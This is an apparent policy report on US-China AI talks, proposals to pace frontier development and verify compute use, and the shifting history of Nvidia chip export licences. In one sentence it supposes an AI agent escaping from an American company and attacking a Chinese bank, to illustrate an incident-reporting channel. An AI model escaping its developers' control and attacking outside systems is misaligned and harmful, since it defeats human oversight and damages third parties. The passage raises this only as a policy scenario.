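In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's term "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

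On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that when Trump agreed to the channel, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

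Nothing announced so far from the talks between the United States and China limits training, delays a release or lets either country inspect the other's laboratories. The talks could still help if both governments would prefer strict rules but each doubts that the other would adopt them, because learning what Chinese regulators test for could reduce American doubts.

The incident channel has a more limited purpose. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing incident, and the other government might never learn of it unless the damage crossed the border.

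### Coordinated pacing and its verification

Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress, followed by global cooperation. If all frontier developers slowed down by the same proportion, each would keep its position relative to the others. But American companies that agreed to delay products might break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

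An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. If the Americans are six months ahead and slow to half speed, a Chinese company that continues at full speed will catch up in 12 months. If the lead is four months, catching up will take eight.

If a slowdown included China, each side would need to check that the other had slowed down. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 100,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, but 1,000 chips would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small computing centres and concentrate on very large ones, which also need a great deal of power and cooling.

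Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. In China's case, they would have to track chips made by Huawei and other domestic companies too. Even then, inspectors could miss progress that doesn't depend on large training runs, such as better methods or longer computation when a model answers.

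Rival countries can start with agreements they are able to verify. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI might similarly cover only the number and size of the largest data centres.

### Export controls as a way to gain time

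American export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If the controls lengthen America's lead from six months to 12, a 30-day safety review takes up a twelfth of the lead instead of a sixth. In an April statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), the chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees said the controls had strengthened America's advantage.

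But the controls don't oblige a government to use the extra time for safety, and some supporters of the controls have a reason not to. In *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast said that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". A legislator who believes this will be reluctant to give up even a month for a safety review.

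Critics doubt the controls lengthen the lead at all. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening, and think the controls may have pushed China to build cheaper models and its own chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's success was a failure for the policy, because the company either didn't need American chips or got them despite the ban. But DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips, and the gap might have narrowed faster without controls. Even Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) quotes a Chinese industry expert who expects the gap in top models to last "for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are expensive.

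Export controls may also intensify the rivalry. Beijing denounced three export-control bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). When Washington tightened its rules again in November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so greater enmity could cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. If a control doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

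### The chip licences for China

Export controls are meant to relieve competitive pressure, but companies that want to sell chips put pressure on the controls themselves.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Trump administration lifts its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Looser |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
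| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets conditions for H200 sales | Looser, with limits |
| By May 2026 | The department approves nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | The department restricts remote use of chips in data centres abroad | Tighter |
| 3 December 2026 | The last of the necessary congressional leaders agrees to put three export-control bills into the annual defence bill | Tighter, if it passes |

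According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to ask for Chinese access to leading American chips when the administration sought comments in March 2025. A few months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to lift the H20 ban by arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar argument in public, so officials may have believed it and not just been doing Nvidia a favour.

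The January rule required the chips to be tested independently in the United States and buyers to screen their customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). It also capped sales to China at half the volume sold in America and gave the US government up to 25% of the revenue, as the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports. Like the Minerals Management Service, the government therefore earned more when it allowed more of the activity it was supposed to control. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, so the government's share could be as much as $600 million.

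The Commerce Department showed its draft conditions to Nvidia, which relayed edits from the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) says it isn't clear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

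Nvidia increased its yearly lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, though spending alone doesn't prove influence.

The department approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to export, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba got 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips it wanted. Tencent got all 150,000 it wanted, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025. China also restricted sales. When the first H200s arrived in August, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

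Other chips probably arrived illegally. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), the technology analyst Gregory Allen says billions of dollars' worth have reached China, some of them going to military research organisations. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them.

Diplomacy also delayed tougher limits. Trump reportedly put them off before the Shenzhen summit, telling reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department still issued its remote access rule three days before the meeting.

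Under that rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote use of more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 760 H200 chips, which would take roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers centres far too small to train a frontier model. Companies can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese use. The rule also removed the Biden administration's control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

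Congress then moved further than the administration. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying that removed a chip bill from the defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that three bills survived the same process this year. One would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban as permanent. The others would require location tracking or inventory monitoring and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. An industry group that included Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use software capable of tracking chips.

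Many legislators had wanted stricter chip controls before the change. In January, a House committee approved an earlier version of the chip ban by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026).

These reversals make export controls an unreliable basis for safety rules. If a country adopts a six-month review because it expects to stay a year ahead, looser controls on chip sales could shrink that lead and make the review seem too long before the country has examined many models. Trump has already suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. A 30-day review would be easier to keep if the lead shrank.
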